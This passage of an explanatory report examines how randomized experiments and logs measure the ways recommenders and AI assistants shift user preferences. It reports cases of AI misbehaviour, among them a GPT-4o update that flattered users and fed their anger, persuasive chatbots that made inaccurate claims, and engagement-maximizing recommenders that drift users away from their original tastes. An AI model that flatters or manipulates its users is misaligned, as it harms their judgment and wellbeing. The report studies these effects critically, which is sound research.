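Better information would still be a serious alternative explanation for the gap, because A's users have probably eaten more ramen and know better whether they like it. The researchers could give a random half of each group several ramen meals before the final choice. If the gap closes among the people who got these meals, because B's users now choose noodles as often as A's, A had probably helped its users discover a taste they already had. If the gap stays the same, a changed preference becomes more plausible. But a few meals might not teach B's users what A's users learned in six months, and many meals might create a new taste in them, in which case the experiment could not cleanly separate learning about a taste from acquiring one.

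## Effects that pass through retraining, other users and producers

An experiment on individual users may show that policy A gave people a taste for noodles and policy B did not. To predict from it what would happen if the recipe app switched everyone from B to A, researchers also need the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA). Under SUTVA, one user's assignment does not affect another user's outcome (there is no *interference*), and each policy works the same way in the experiment as it would if everyone had it.

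Recommenders can break this assumption in three ways. The company may retrain its system on what people did during the experiment, so a brief treatment changes the recommendation policy. Both groups' clicks may train the same models, so one group's clicks affect what the other group sees. And people who post may adapt to the ranking that most of their audience gets, which changes the posts available to both groups.

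### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied the effects of a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late.

The platform had randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. It dropped the bonus once the user had received one of the clips. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and the campaign lasted eight days, so the bonus changed at most one of that user's roughly 3,200 recommendations.

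The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of the same size. About 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The effect on total use fell to between 0.8% and 1% for six weeks, close to the smallest effect the study could detect, and then disappeared.

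Luo and colleagues also estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a clip because of the campaign. This percentage is probably too high, because it compares their increase with an average that includes the roughly one-third of the sample who never opened the app at night. But the reminder may have reduced late-night use for some people. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treated group used it slightly less at night, though the difference was only marginally significant.

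The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little evidence that they wanted more. The campaign acted as forced exploration. People responded well to the clip, and the system adjusted their feeds accordingly.

Their model makes this precise. Let $\theta$ be the share of celebrity-related videos that would suit a viewer best, and $m$ the system's current estimate of it. New data move the estimate to

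$$m + \omega(\theta - m), \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau}{\tau_m + \tau}$$

where $\tau_m$ is the precision of the old estimate and $\tau$ the precision of the new data. Updating a policy has costs, so the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range below the threshold an *inaction zone*.

For example, a viewer's ideal share might be 50% when the system's estimate is 10%, and the threshold for changing the feed might be 10 points. If ordinary use gives $\omega = 0.1$, the estimate moves by 4 points and the feed stays the same each week. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.4, the estimate moves by 16 points and the feed changes. The feed stays changed after the campaign because nothing prompts the platform to reverse the change.

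### Did the system learn, or did the viewers change?

The treated users were still watching more videos two months later. The clip could have changed what they wanted, but a change in the system could also explain the increase, so Luo and colleagues looked for signs of one.

Recommendations shifted in the eight weeks after the campaign. Games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' feeds than of the control group's, celebrity entertainment took up a 0.6% larger share, and current affairs took up a 1.3% smaller share. The gains were largest in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the experiment. This would be expected if the system had revised its estimate of people's interest in celebrities, but also if people had come to like this kind of entertainment more and the system had followed their clicks.

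The researchers also expected the biggest change among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would have had the most left to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern. Celebrity content rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle groups and hardly at all in the most exposed group. But the estimated differences between these groups are only about one and a half times their standard errors, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

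The most informative evidence on taste is the share of recommended videos that people watched, which rose in almost every category. A change in the mix of categories would not by itself raise the share within each one, so Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had also become better at choosing videos within categories. The same rise would occur if people had come to like short videos more in general.

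If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this share should have risen most in the categories closest to celebrity entertainment. The researchers found no significant relationship ($p = 0.23$), although their estimates are consistent with a relationship about half as steep as the one for recommendations. They also found no effect on live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover. This is evidence against people having grown more attached to the whole platform, but Luo and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that explanation.

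A habit of staying up late might also explain much of the difference between the two groups' feeds. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at 2 a.m. may get more games and less news even if the system's estimate of their tastes hasn't changed. Comparing the feeds at the same hour would test this.

The weeks after the campaign were in effect a post-period, so the lasting difference combines user learning with personalization. To separate them, the platform could have frozen the histories of a random half of each group, as in the Freeze design. If treated users in that half had still watched more, that would have shown that the users themselves had changed in some way. Without such a test, the experiment provides much better evidence that one clip had lasting effects than about why it did.

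### Algorithms that learn from each other's users

The Chinese platform also trained its models on all users' behavior together, so the control group may have received some of the same changes. Luo and colleagues think this effect was small because only a tenth of users were in the campaign, and they think it would make their estimates too low. The problem can be much worse in an ordinary A/B test with two equal groups.

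*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *symbiosis bias* for the error that arises when two algorithms under test learn from each other's users. This error can make the worse algorithm score higher in the test.

Suppose 20% of people tap on ramen when the recipe app shows it and 10% tap on curry, but ramen has the worse record because by chance it got few taps early on. A *greedy* algorithm always shows the dish with the best record. On its own, it would keep showing curry and get taps on 10% of visits. An exploring algorithm picks one of the two dishes at random on a tenth of visits. Ramen soon has the better record, and from then on the exploring algorithm gets taps on 19.5% of visits.

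If the company tests the two algorithms on a shared log, the greedy one also learns from the explorer's ramen visits. It switches to ramen and gets 20%, because it never uses a visit to try curry. It wins by half a percentage point, although it would lose by 9.5 points if each algorithm ran the app alone. If the company then gives everyone the greedy algorithm, the app will miss the next good dish that has an unlucky start.

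Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that such reversals happen when the greedy algorithm shares data with several standard exploring algorithms. They define an algorithm's loss as the number of successes it misses compared with always showing the best item. The greedy algorithm's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of recommendations when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit with shared data, however long the test runs. The test still picks the better algorithm when the other one is worse because it explores too much.

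They also propose a check that fits how companies usually launch changes. The company gradually moves more users to the apparent winner and watches the average result across both groups. If the average falls, the winner probably depended on the other algorithm's exploration, which decreases as that algorithm loses users.

Sharing data can also harm an algorithm. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which algorithm B uses information that algorithm A doesn't have. For instance, B might have data on which users are vegetarian and recommend tofu only to them. They tap on it often, and A, which lacks that data, learns from the shared log that people in general like tofu. A then performs worse than it would alone.

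The main danger in measuring preference shifts is that shared data make the two groups' experiences more alike. Suppose policy A would show ramen on 60% of evenings and policy B on 10%, and that each increase of ten percentage points raises a user's liking for ramen by 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The true induced shift is one point. If clicks from A's users lead B to show ramen on 25% of evenings, the experiment will find a shift of only 0.7 points.

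Brennan and colleagues found signs of this on a large recommender used by millions of people. The operator had boosted recently published content in a random 25% of countries. Viewing of such content also rose in the other countries, and it rose more in those whose viewing habits were similar to the boosted countries'. The researchers call this evidence less than rigorous because it compares countries before and after the change. Viewing in countries with similar tastes might have changed in similar ways anyway.

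### Giving each algorithm its own data

Training each algorithm only on its own users' data would prevent the reversal in the ramen example, but it leaves each algorithm with less data to learn from, which affects some algorithms more than others. If the new version has 5% of users and the old one has 95%, the new version is at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have after launch. The company can avoid this imbalance by comparing two groups of 5% and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Separate training also requires the company to train and store two sets of models, which Li and colleagues consider impractical for companies that run many tests at once.

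*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between full sharing and full separation of logs in a system that bids for advertising space. The new model learns from an impression the old model bought only if the two models roughly agree about it. With 30 candidate ads, the filter might require that the new model ranks the chosen ad in its top three and would have bid at least 80% as much as the old model. In a live test, filtering brought results such as the click rate closer to those of a model trained without interference than full sharing or full separation did. The best settings varied from case to case, so a company has to search for them.

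Another approach, which Brennan and colleagues attribute to Nian Si, weights each log entry based on how likely each algorithm was to produce it. It resembles inverse-propensity weighting and needs the same kind of information, so a platform that records its propensities already has some of it.

These methods reduce the influence of one group's data on the other group's recommendations. A company can still retrain a policy on data from that policy's own group, which the Switch, Freeze and Clustered designs assume won't happen. Both groups' recommendations also still come from the same pool of posts.

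### Posts written for the ranking

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds has focused too much on the people who read them. Ranking gives some messages more attention, and people who post notice what spreads and produce more of it. Over time, this changes what everyone can read. Clementson thinks this is why experiments on short-term persuasion can have mixed results even if ranking does serious harm to public debate.

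An experiment on individual users can't detect this effect, because both groups read posts from people who write for the existing ranking. Participants who got a chronological Facebook feed in 2020 still read posts whose authors were competing for attention in ranked feeds. Write $s_A$ for the posts people produce when almost everyone has policy A, and $s_B$ for what they would produce under B. The full shift from a platform-wide change is then

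$$u(A,s_A) - u(B,s_B) = \underbrace{[u(A,s_A) - u(B,s_A)]}_{\text{user-level experiment}} + \underbrace{[u(B,s_A) - u(B,s_B)]}_{\text{effect of supply}}$$

A user's appetite for political quarrels might be 7 under A, 6.8 if she alone moved to B, and 5.5 if everyone had moved to B years ago and angry posts no longer attracted much attention. The experiment would detect only 0.2 points of the 1.5-point shift.

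This is a good argument that null results from user-level experiments can't settle the question, but it doesn't establish that the effect of supply is large, or even that it has the same sign. Clementson's article is a commentary, and the other evidence covers only parts of the causal chain.

Some producers pay attention to ranking. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) recounts that in 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned about a Facebook update that was boosting junk and divisive content. Platforms also try to influence producers. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a ranking system that estimates how much each person's posting depends on feedback, then directs more of the audience's attention to people who are likely to post more as a result.

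The most direct test is a Twitter field experiment reported in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni and colleagues, 2026). Twitter showed some users' posts to more people, which on average brought them more engagement. Users' estimated responses varied widely, and most users didn't respond significantly.

Clementson's argument could still hold despite this, because a few responsive people could be enough to change the mix of posts. If 1,000 people post once a day and 100 of them write angry posts, 10% of posts are angry. If attention leads 30 of the angry writers to post three times a day, the share rises to 15%, even though 97% of people haven't changed. The Twitter experiment tested whether more attention changes what people do. To test the argument about supply, researchers would have to reward one kind of post more than another and see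 whether the mix of posts changed.

Exploration may affect what producers make. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* treats producers as competitors for limited attention. In its model, high exploration encourages them to make content with broad appeal, while low exploration leads them to specialize. A platform that explored much more to measure its users' preferences might therefore change the content available to them.

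### Randomizing whole communities

An experimenter can include the effects of shared data and supply by assigning whole groups of people to the same policy. The groups in such a *cluster-randomized* experiment might be countries, regions or sets of users who watch similar things. If most of what people in a region watch also comes from that region, its producers will face mainly one ranking and can adapt to it.

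Brennan and colleagues provide a simple way to compare clusters with separate training data. Suppose A's users generate more useful data than B's, and this would add $g$ to A's lead if each algorithm ran on the whole platform. A user-level test with shared data captures none of $g$, because both algorithms learn from the same mixture. With separate data and two equal groups, the test captures $g/2$, because each algorithm learns from half as many people. With clusters, it captures $(1-c)g$, where $c$ is the share of learning that crosses cluster boundaries. Clusters therefore capture more of $g$ than separate data does if $c < 1/2$, provided that the same data would help both algorithms equally.

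In their simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, every design they tried reduced the average error, but clustering reduced it least. The most effective design divided both the users and the items, so that each group of users could see only its own half of the items. On a real platform, this would deprive people of half of what they might want to watch. Clustering did not introduce a new error from having less data or fewer items, but its estimates were less precise.

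The loss of precision is severe for preference studies. In the earlier example of a single choice between ramen and curry, detecting a gap of two percentage points took about 9,800 people in each group. Now suppose that communities differ in their average liking for ramen, with a standard deviation of five points. Even if the experimenter measures each community's average perfectly, the number of communities needed in each group is

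$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 5^2}{2^2} = 98$$

That makes 196 communities in all. Surveying more people in each one doesn't help, because the noise comes from differences between communities.

Measuring every community before the experiment reduces the number of communities needed. If the earlier averages predict 90% of the variation between communities, about ten in each group may be enough. Supply effects take time to appear, though, because producers have to notice a new ranking and change what they make, and the earlier averages become less useful as the months pass. With only ten communities in each group, a local election or a popular new cooking show in one or two of them could also noticeably change the result.

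A company can avoid comparing different communities by switching everyone back and forth between two policies, which is called a *switchback* design. Li and colleagues point out that a purchase made under one policy may result from a recommendation made under the other. This carry-over makes the design unsuitable for measuring preference shifts, because the experimenter would attribute to one policy part of the change that the other caused.

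## Randomized measurement of AI assistants

An AI assistant makes more random choices than a feed does, because chance affects nearly every word it writes, and its operator can record the exact probability of each choice. These properties would normally help researchers reuse existing logs, but two language models so rarely write the same text that a log from one contains very little information about the other. Most of the evidence about how assistants change people therefore comes from experiments that researchers set up for the purpose.

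### Words, votes and versions

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the system randomly draws one according to those probabilities. Someone who asks twice whether to quit her job may therefore get an encouraging answer the first time and a cautious one the second. Because of this randomness, each answer is a small experiment on a single output.

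Operators also show some users *paired answers* to the same question and ask them to vote for the better one. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes this as a common kind of test. As with interleaving, the vote measures what a user prefers now, not how either model has changed her. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses logs of people's rankings to estimate how well another model would match their judgments. This avoids a new study, but the judgments still reflect what people wanted when they made them.

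Finally, operators assign users to different *model versions*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries each promising ChatGPT update on a small number of users. It then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answer they choose when shown two, and how they use the product. Such a test could help measure preference shifts if it lasted for months.

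### Exact propensities, almost no overlap

An answer's propensity is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If $x$ is the conversation so far and the answer $a$ consists of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_K$, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(a_k \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

For a whole conversation, the analyst multiplies the propensities of all the assistant's answers. The user's messages need no weights because their probabilities, given the same conversation so far, don't depend on which model is running and therefore cancel.

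The difficulty is the length of the product. Suppose that at every token the old model chooses between two equally likely options, while the new model favors one of them by 55% to 45%. Each token then has a weight of 1.1 or 0.9, and the average squared weight is 1.01. These averages multiply along the text. Dividing the number of logged texts by the average squared weight again gives the equivalent number of unweighted texts:

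| Length of text | Average squared weight | Unweighted equivalent of a million logged texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| 500 tokens | 145 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | 48 |
| 2,000 tokens | 440 million | Less than one |

Two thousand tokens is a conversation with perhaps four fairly long answers. Real models' predictions are almost identical for some tokens and very different for others, so the table only illustrates how quickly the information disappears.

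Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured the overlap for single answers to 4,961 questions that people had asked chatbots. They logged answers from one model and reweighted them to evaluate others. The effective sample size was 0.6% of the log, or about 30 answers, for the same model with different standing instructions, and 0.7% for a larger model from the same family.

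They also evaluated an identical copy of the logging model, so every weight should have been 1. The effective sample size was only 26% of the actual sample size, because the probabilities they recomputed afterward didn't match the ones used to sample the original text. A company that saves the probabilities while generating the text should avoid much of this error, but different models would still overlap too little.

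Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80%, but the reweighted estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Evenly weighted answers are of little use if few of them resemble what the new model would write. Adding a prediction model may not help either, since doubly robust estimates also did poorly in a simulation in *OTROPE* (2026) once overlap was weak.

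Even two ways of using the same model can overlap very little. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers systems that generate several answers and show the one with the highest automatic score. On a set of math problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 to about 25 when the system being evaluated picked the best of 256 answers.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating new answers with the new model and having another model grade them, after checking a sample of the grades against a better judge. This method ranked pairs of models correctly 94% of the time. It works for measuring text quality because anyone with access to the model can generate more text to grade. But a company can't generate the preferences a user would have had after six months with the new model.

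### Grouping answers by a feature

The usual remedy is to treat groups of answers, rather than each distinct text, as the actions. An analyst can sort answers by a feature such as agreement or warmth and weight the groups.

Suppose an old version of an assistant agrees with users' plans in 50% of its answers and a new version in 80%. Logged answers that agree get a weight of 1.6, and the rest get 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.36, so a million logged answers are equivalent to 735,000 unweighted ones. After 20 answers per user, a million users are still equivalent to about 2,100. Grouping only delays the problem, though, because the log is useless again after 100 answers per user.

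Grouping also requires the new assumption that answers in the same group affect people equally under both versions. Suppose the old version agrees with users in half of its answers and the new version in 80%. The old version agrees cautiously, and each such answer raises a user's later desire for agreement by one point, while other answers leave it unchanged. The average rise is 0.5 points per answer under the old version, and reweighting gives an estimate of 0.8 for the new one. But if the new version agrees gushingly, and each gushing answer adds three points, its true average is 2.4. The analyst would report a difference of 0.3 points when the real one is 1.9.

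*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) relaxes this assumption by weighting the groups and using a model to predict differences within them. The estimate then depends on that model, which can't learn about gushing agreement from a log that contains none.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) groups a working assistant's answers by tool and style, and uses a statistical model to estimate the propensities from the log. It evaluates one turn at a time and does not claim to provide an unbiased measure of a policy's long-term value.

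Random token sampling also varies more than agreement. Answers that agree with the user may be shorter or more cheerful than other answers to the same question, so comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of all these differences. Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by building versions of the assistant that differ mainly in one feature and assigning people to them.

### A favorable test of a sycophantic model

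*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

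The update generally scored well on OpenAI's prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this version won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

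The A/B test may have been quite accurate about what it measured, since people can like flattery and come back for more of it. But the test was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and those ratings were also among the test's measures, so a good result was partly a sign that the training had worked. Because the company looked at aggregate figures, it could also easily have missed harm to a few susceptible users.

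*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that such tests have probably done little to shape assistants so far, because each test provides only one bit of information, whether to launch an update. The argument is reasonable for tests that choose between finished models. But training on users' ratings gives the model much more information about what people like, and OpenAI thinks this training probably contributed to the problem.

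OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help if people tire of flattery, but it wouldn't reveal a preference shift, because someone who has come to want flattery will be satisfied with an assistant that provides it. OpenAI's two accounts also contain no evidence about whether the update changed what users wanted, and most users had it for only a few days.

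### Opinions right after a conversation

The largest experiments on how assistants affect people measure opinions immediately before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes.

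One comparison resembles a company's own test of two model versions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points relative to a control group, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Both are probably about the same size and differ in *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. A routine update can therefore change how strongly an assistant influences people's opinions. However, the researchers told both versions to persuade, so the result doesn't measure how much they influence people who ask for ordinary help, such as with writing a letter.

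Much of the influence seems to come from information. Models told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. Someone who turns against a policy after hearing a false claim about its cost may have changed a belief rather than a preference.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations meant to weaken conspiracy beliefs. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group. A single tailored message had most of this effect. When the researchers counted dropouts as unchanged, belief was 12.5 points below the control group's after a full dialogue and 10.3 points below after one message. This is somewhat encouraging for using logs, since the effect of one answer is much easier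 to estimate than that of a long conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger gap, with conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static 200-word message.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they measure people's views too soon to show whether a change lasts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) records people's final position right after they have talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), with 1,035 participants, acknowledges that it can't distinguish a lasting change of attitude from temporary compliance.

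Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. At that rate, an opinion that moved ten points during the conversation would still be about four points from where it started. This is a substantial effect for nine minutes of conversation, but measuring opinions only on the day would have overestimated the lasting change by a factor of about two and a half.

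### Four weeks with a chatbot

Other trials keep people on one kind of assistant for several weeks. In one, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether it communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

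Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but nobody randomized how much they used it, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. The null result for the assigned conditions is better evidence, though it doesn't rule out modest effects. If a third of the participants were in each mode, a simple comparison between two modes could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more. Adjusting for participants' initial answers would make somewhat smaller differences detectable. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't compare using one with using none.

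In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to adjust one trait, to make five versions of the same model. These ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

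At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to four points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6.0 points), and at the end of the month they intended more strongly to seek AI companionship (by 5.8 points, 95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between *liking* an experience and *wanting* more of it.

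The increase in future intentions is probably the closest thing to a published estimate of how much an AI assistant shifts its users' preferences. It was measured against a deliberately distant chatbot, so the shift relative to an ordinary chatbot could be smaller. Intentions were highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the warmest one, so here too the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

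In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same question a month later. The effect on their intentions was 1.3 points and not significant. Their effect could be smaller than the daily users' because they had fewer conversations, or because it faded. The daily users answered at the end of four weeks of conversations, while the others had spent a month without any. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the desire for AI companionship builds up with repeated use. Questioning some of the daily users again after a month's break, and some of the one-conversation group on the day of their conversation, would have helped separate the two explanations.

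### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so differences between the groups couldn't come from one version having learned more about its users.

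Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They still rated friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (0.19 SD). This difference appeared early and persisted. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, 0.20 SD). The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others or how understood they felt by other people.

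The advice result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's preferences changed. The weekly question was about the chatbot each person had been using, so the two groups were rating different products. People might prefer a pleasant chatbot from the first day, which would fit with the difference appearing early. The satisfaction result is more informative because both groups were rating their contact with other people. But it was an exploratory outcome, and the researchers didn't follow participants after the three weeks to see whether the effect lasted.

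The two trials suggest different answers to whether a longer A/B test would have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update. Warmth lost most of its advantage in engagement within a month, but the sycophantic chatbot kept its lead in how helpful people found it and how understood they felt. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that ran a longer test but still relied on user ratings might well have approved the update again.

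### Giving every group the same choice

That three-way choice could serve as a common test after a long trial, like the shared interleaved lists described earlier. At the end of the three-week trial, researchers could have offered everyone the same three unlabeled chatbots and compared how often the sycophantic and neutral groups chose the sycophantic one. With about 340 people in each group, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 11 percentage points.

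A company could run a much larger version by giving different groups of users different models for months, then asking everyone to vote on the same prewritten pairs of answers. No company appears to have published results on preferences or beliefs from its own sampled answers, paired votes or version assignments, though some may have unpublished results. OpenAI's published work on emotional well-being comes close, but *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, for the randomized trial with MIT, the researchers recruited participants through an online service and paid them $100 each.

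An operator can switch off an assistant's memory of past conversations without changing the model, which gives assistants one advantage over recommenders for this kind of experiment. Kirk and colleagues randomized a chatbot's access to past conversations separately from its warmth, and found that this access made no significant difference to how much people liked the chatbot. A company could do the same to separate user learning from personalization.

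Keeping the model itself unchanged would take more effort. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To run a six-month experiment, it would have had to keep one group of users on an old version while everyone else received two or three updates.

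## When a measured shift counts as manipulation

Suppose a company's experiment finds that people who use one version of its assistant for six months end up liking flattery more than people who use another version for the same time. The company has measured an induced preference shift, but it hasn't shown that it manipulated anyone. A piano teacher also changes what pupils enjoy, and few people would call that manipulation. Whether a shift counts as manipulation depends partly on the baseline and partly on things that a comparison of two groups can't reveal, such as how the system caused the change.

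### Five baselines

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what "no recommender" would mean as a baseline. It could mean random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Researchers can also compare people's preferences with the ones they started with, or with those they would endorse on reflection.

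These baselines can disagree even about the direction of a shift. Take a woman whose appetite for political quarrels is 4 on a ten-point scale when an election campaign begins, and 5 after six months of policy A:

| Baseline | Her appetite under the baseline | Shift attributed to A |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 4 | +1 |
| A random recommender | 6 | −1 |
| A chronological feed | 5.5 | −0.5 |
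| No system | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| What she would endorse on reflection | 3 | +2 |

A has made her more quarrelsome than she was initially, but less quarrelsome than a random recommender would have made her, since it would have shown her many more campaign posts. More data wouldn't settle which of these comparisons matters.

Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to measure, since a survey before the experiment is enough. But comparing later preferences with them includes every change over time, even those caused by the election. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a news recommender is supposed to update what its readers believe.

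A random recommender removes the system's choices, but random posts aren't neutral, because they reflect whatever people post most. Few users would put up with them for six months. A chronological feed is available on some platforms, but it favors accounts that post often. It also depends on whom people follow, which X's algorithm had already influenced in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. A comparison with no system at all comes closest to testing whether the user would be better off without it, although she might spend the time on another feed.

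The preferences a user would endorse on reflection are probably closest to what people care about when they worry about manipulation. But they aren't a policy, so an experimenter can't assign people to them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want for themselves, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval afterwards is weak evidence by itself, because the system may have produced it. An experimenter could instead ask everyone before assignment how strong an appetite for quarrels they would like to have, then compare how far their actual appetites end up from those answers under each policy.

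### Safe shifts

In their 2022 paper, which also proposed the method of estimating preferences from logs, Carroll and colleagues choose two shifts they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and flag any policy that takes users far from them. This lets them avoid defining a bad shift. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would develop if the user could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can observe the natural shift, so they use a random recommender as a stand-in.

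Their distance between a policy's shift and a safe one is

$$D = \sum_t E\left[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is her preference at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preference she would have had under the safe shift. The formula values each chosen item twice. If a woman picks ramen on ten evenings, and each bowl is worth 7 to her now but would have been worth 4 under the safe shift, the distance is 30.

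The formula counts only chosen items, so it doesn't include the change if the policy has also put her off salad and she no longer picks it. Positive and negative differences also cancel, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that her preferences are close to the safe ones.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. A *myopic* recommender maximized engagement at the next step, and a *long-horizon* one maximized total engagement. They also trained a version of each whose objective gave equal weight to engagement and to how much the chosen items would be worth under the two safe shifts:

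| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Subtracting either of the last two columns from engagement gives the distance. The ordinary long-horizon recommender was 7.57 from initial preferences and 8.58 from natural ones, about twice as far as the myopic one. Its users came to choose things that had no value to them under their original tastes. The penalty reduced the long-horizon distances to −0.93 and 0.71.

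The comparison shows that a recommender can be trained to avoid such shifts, at least where the designers know how preferences change. The penalized version's good scores are less surprising, because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to judge it. It also got about 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon recommender, a loss the researchers describe as slight. When they had to estimate preferences from simulated logs, they put the ordinary recommender's distance from natural preferences at about 3.5 instead of 8.6. It still scored worse than the penalized version, but a company that used a fixed limit could have let it through.

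### Whose preferences decide

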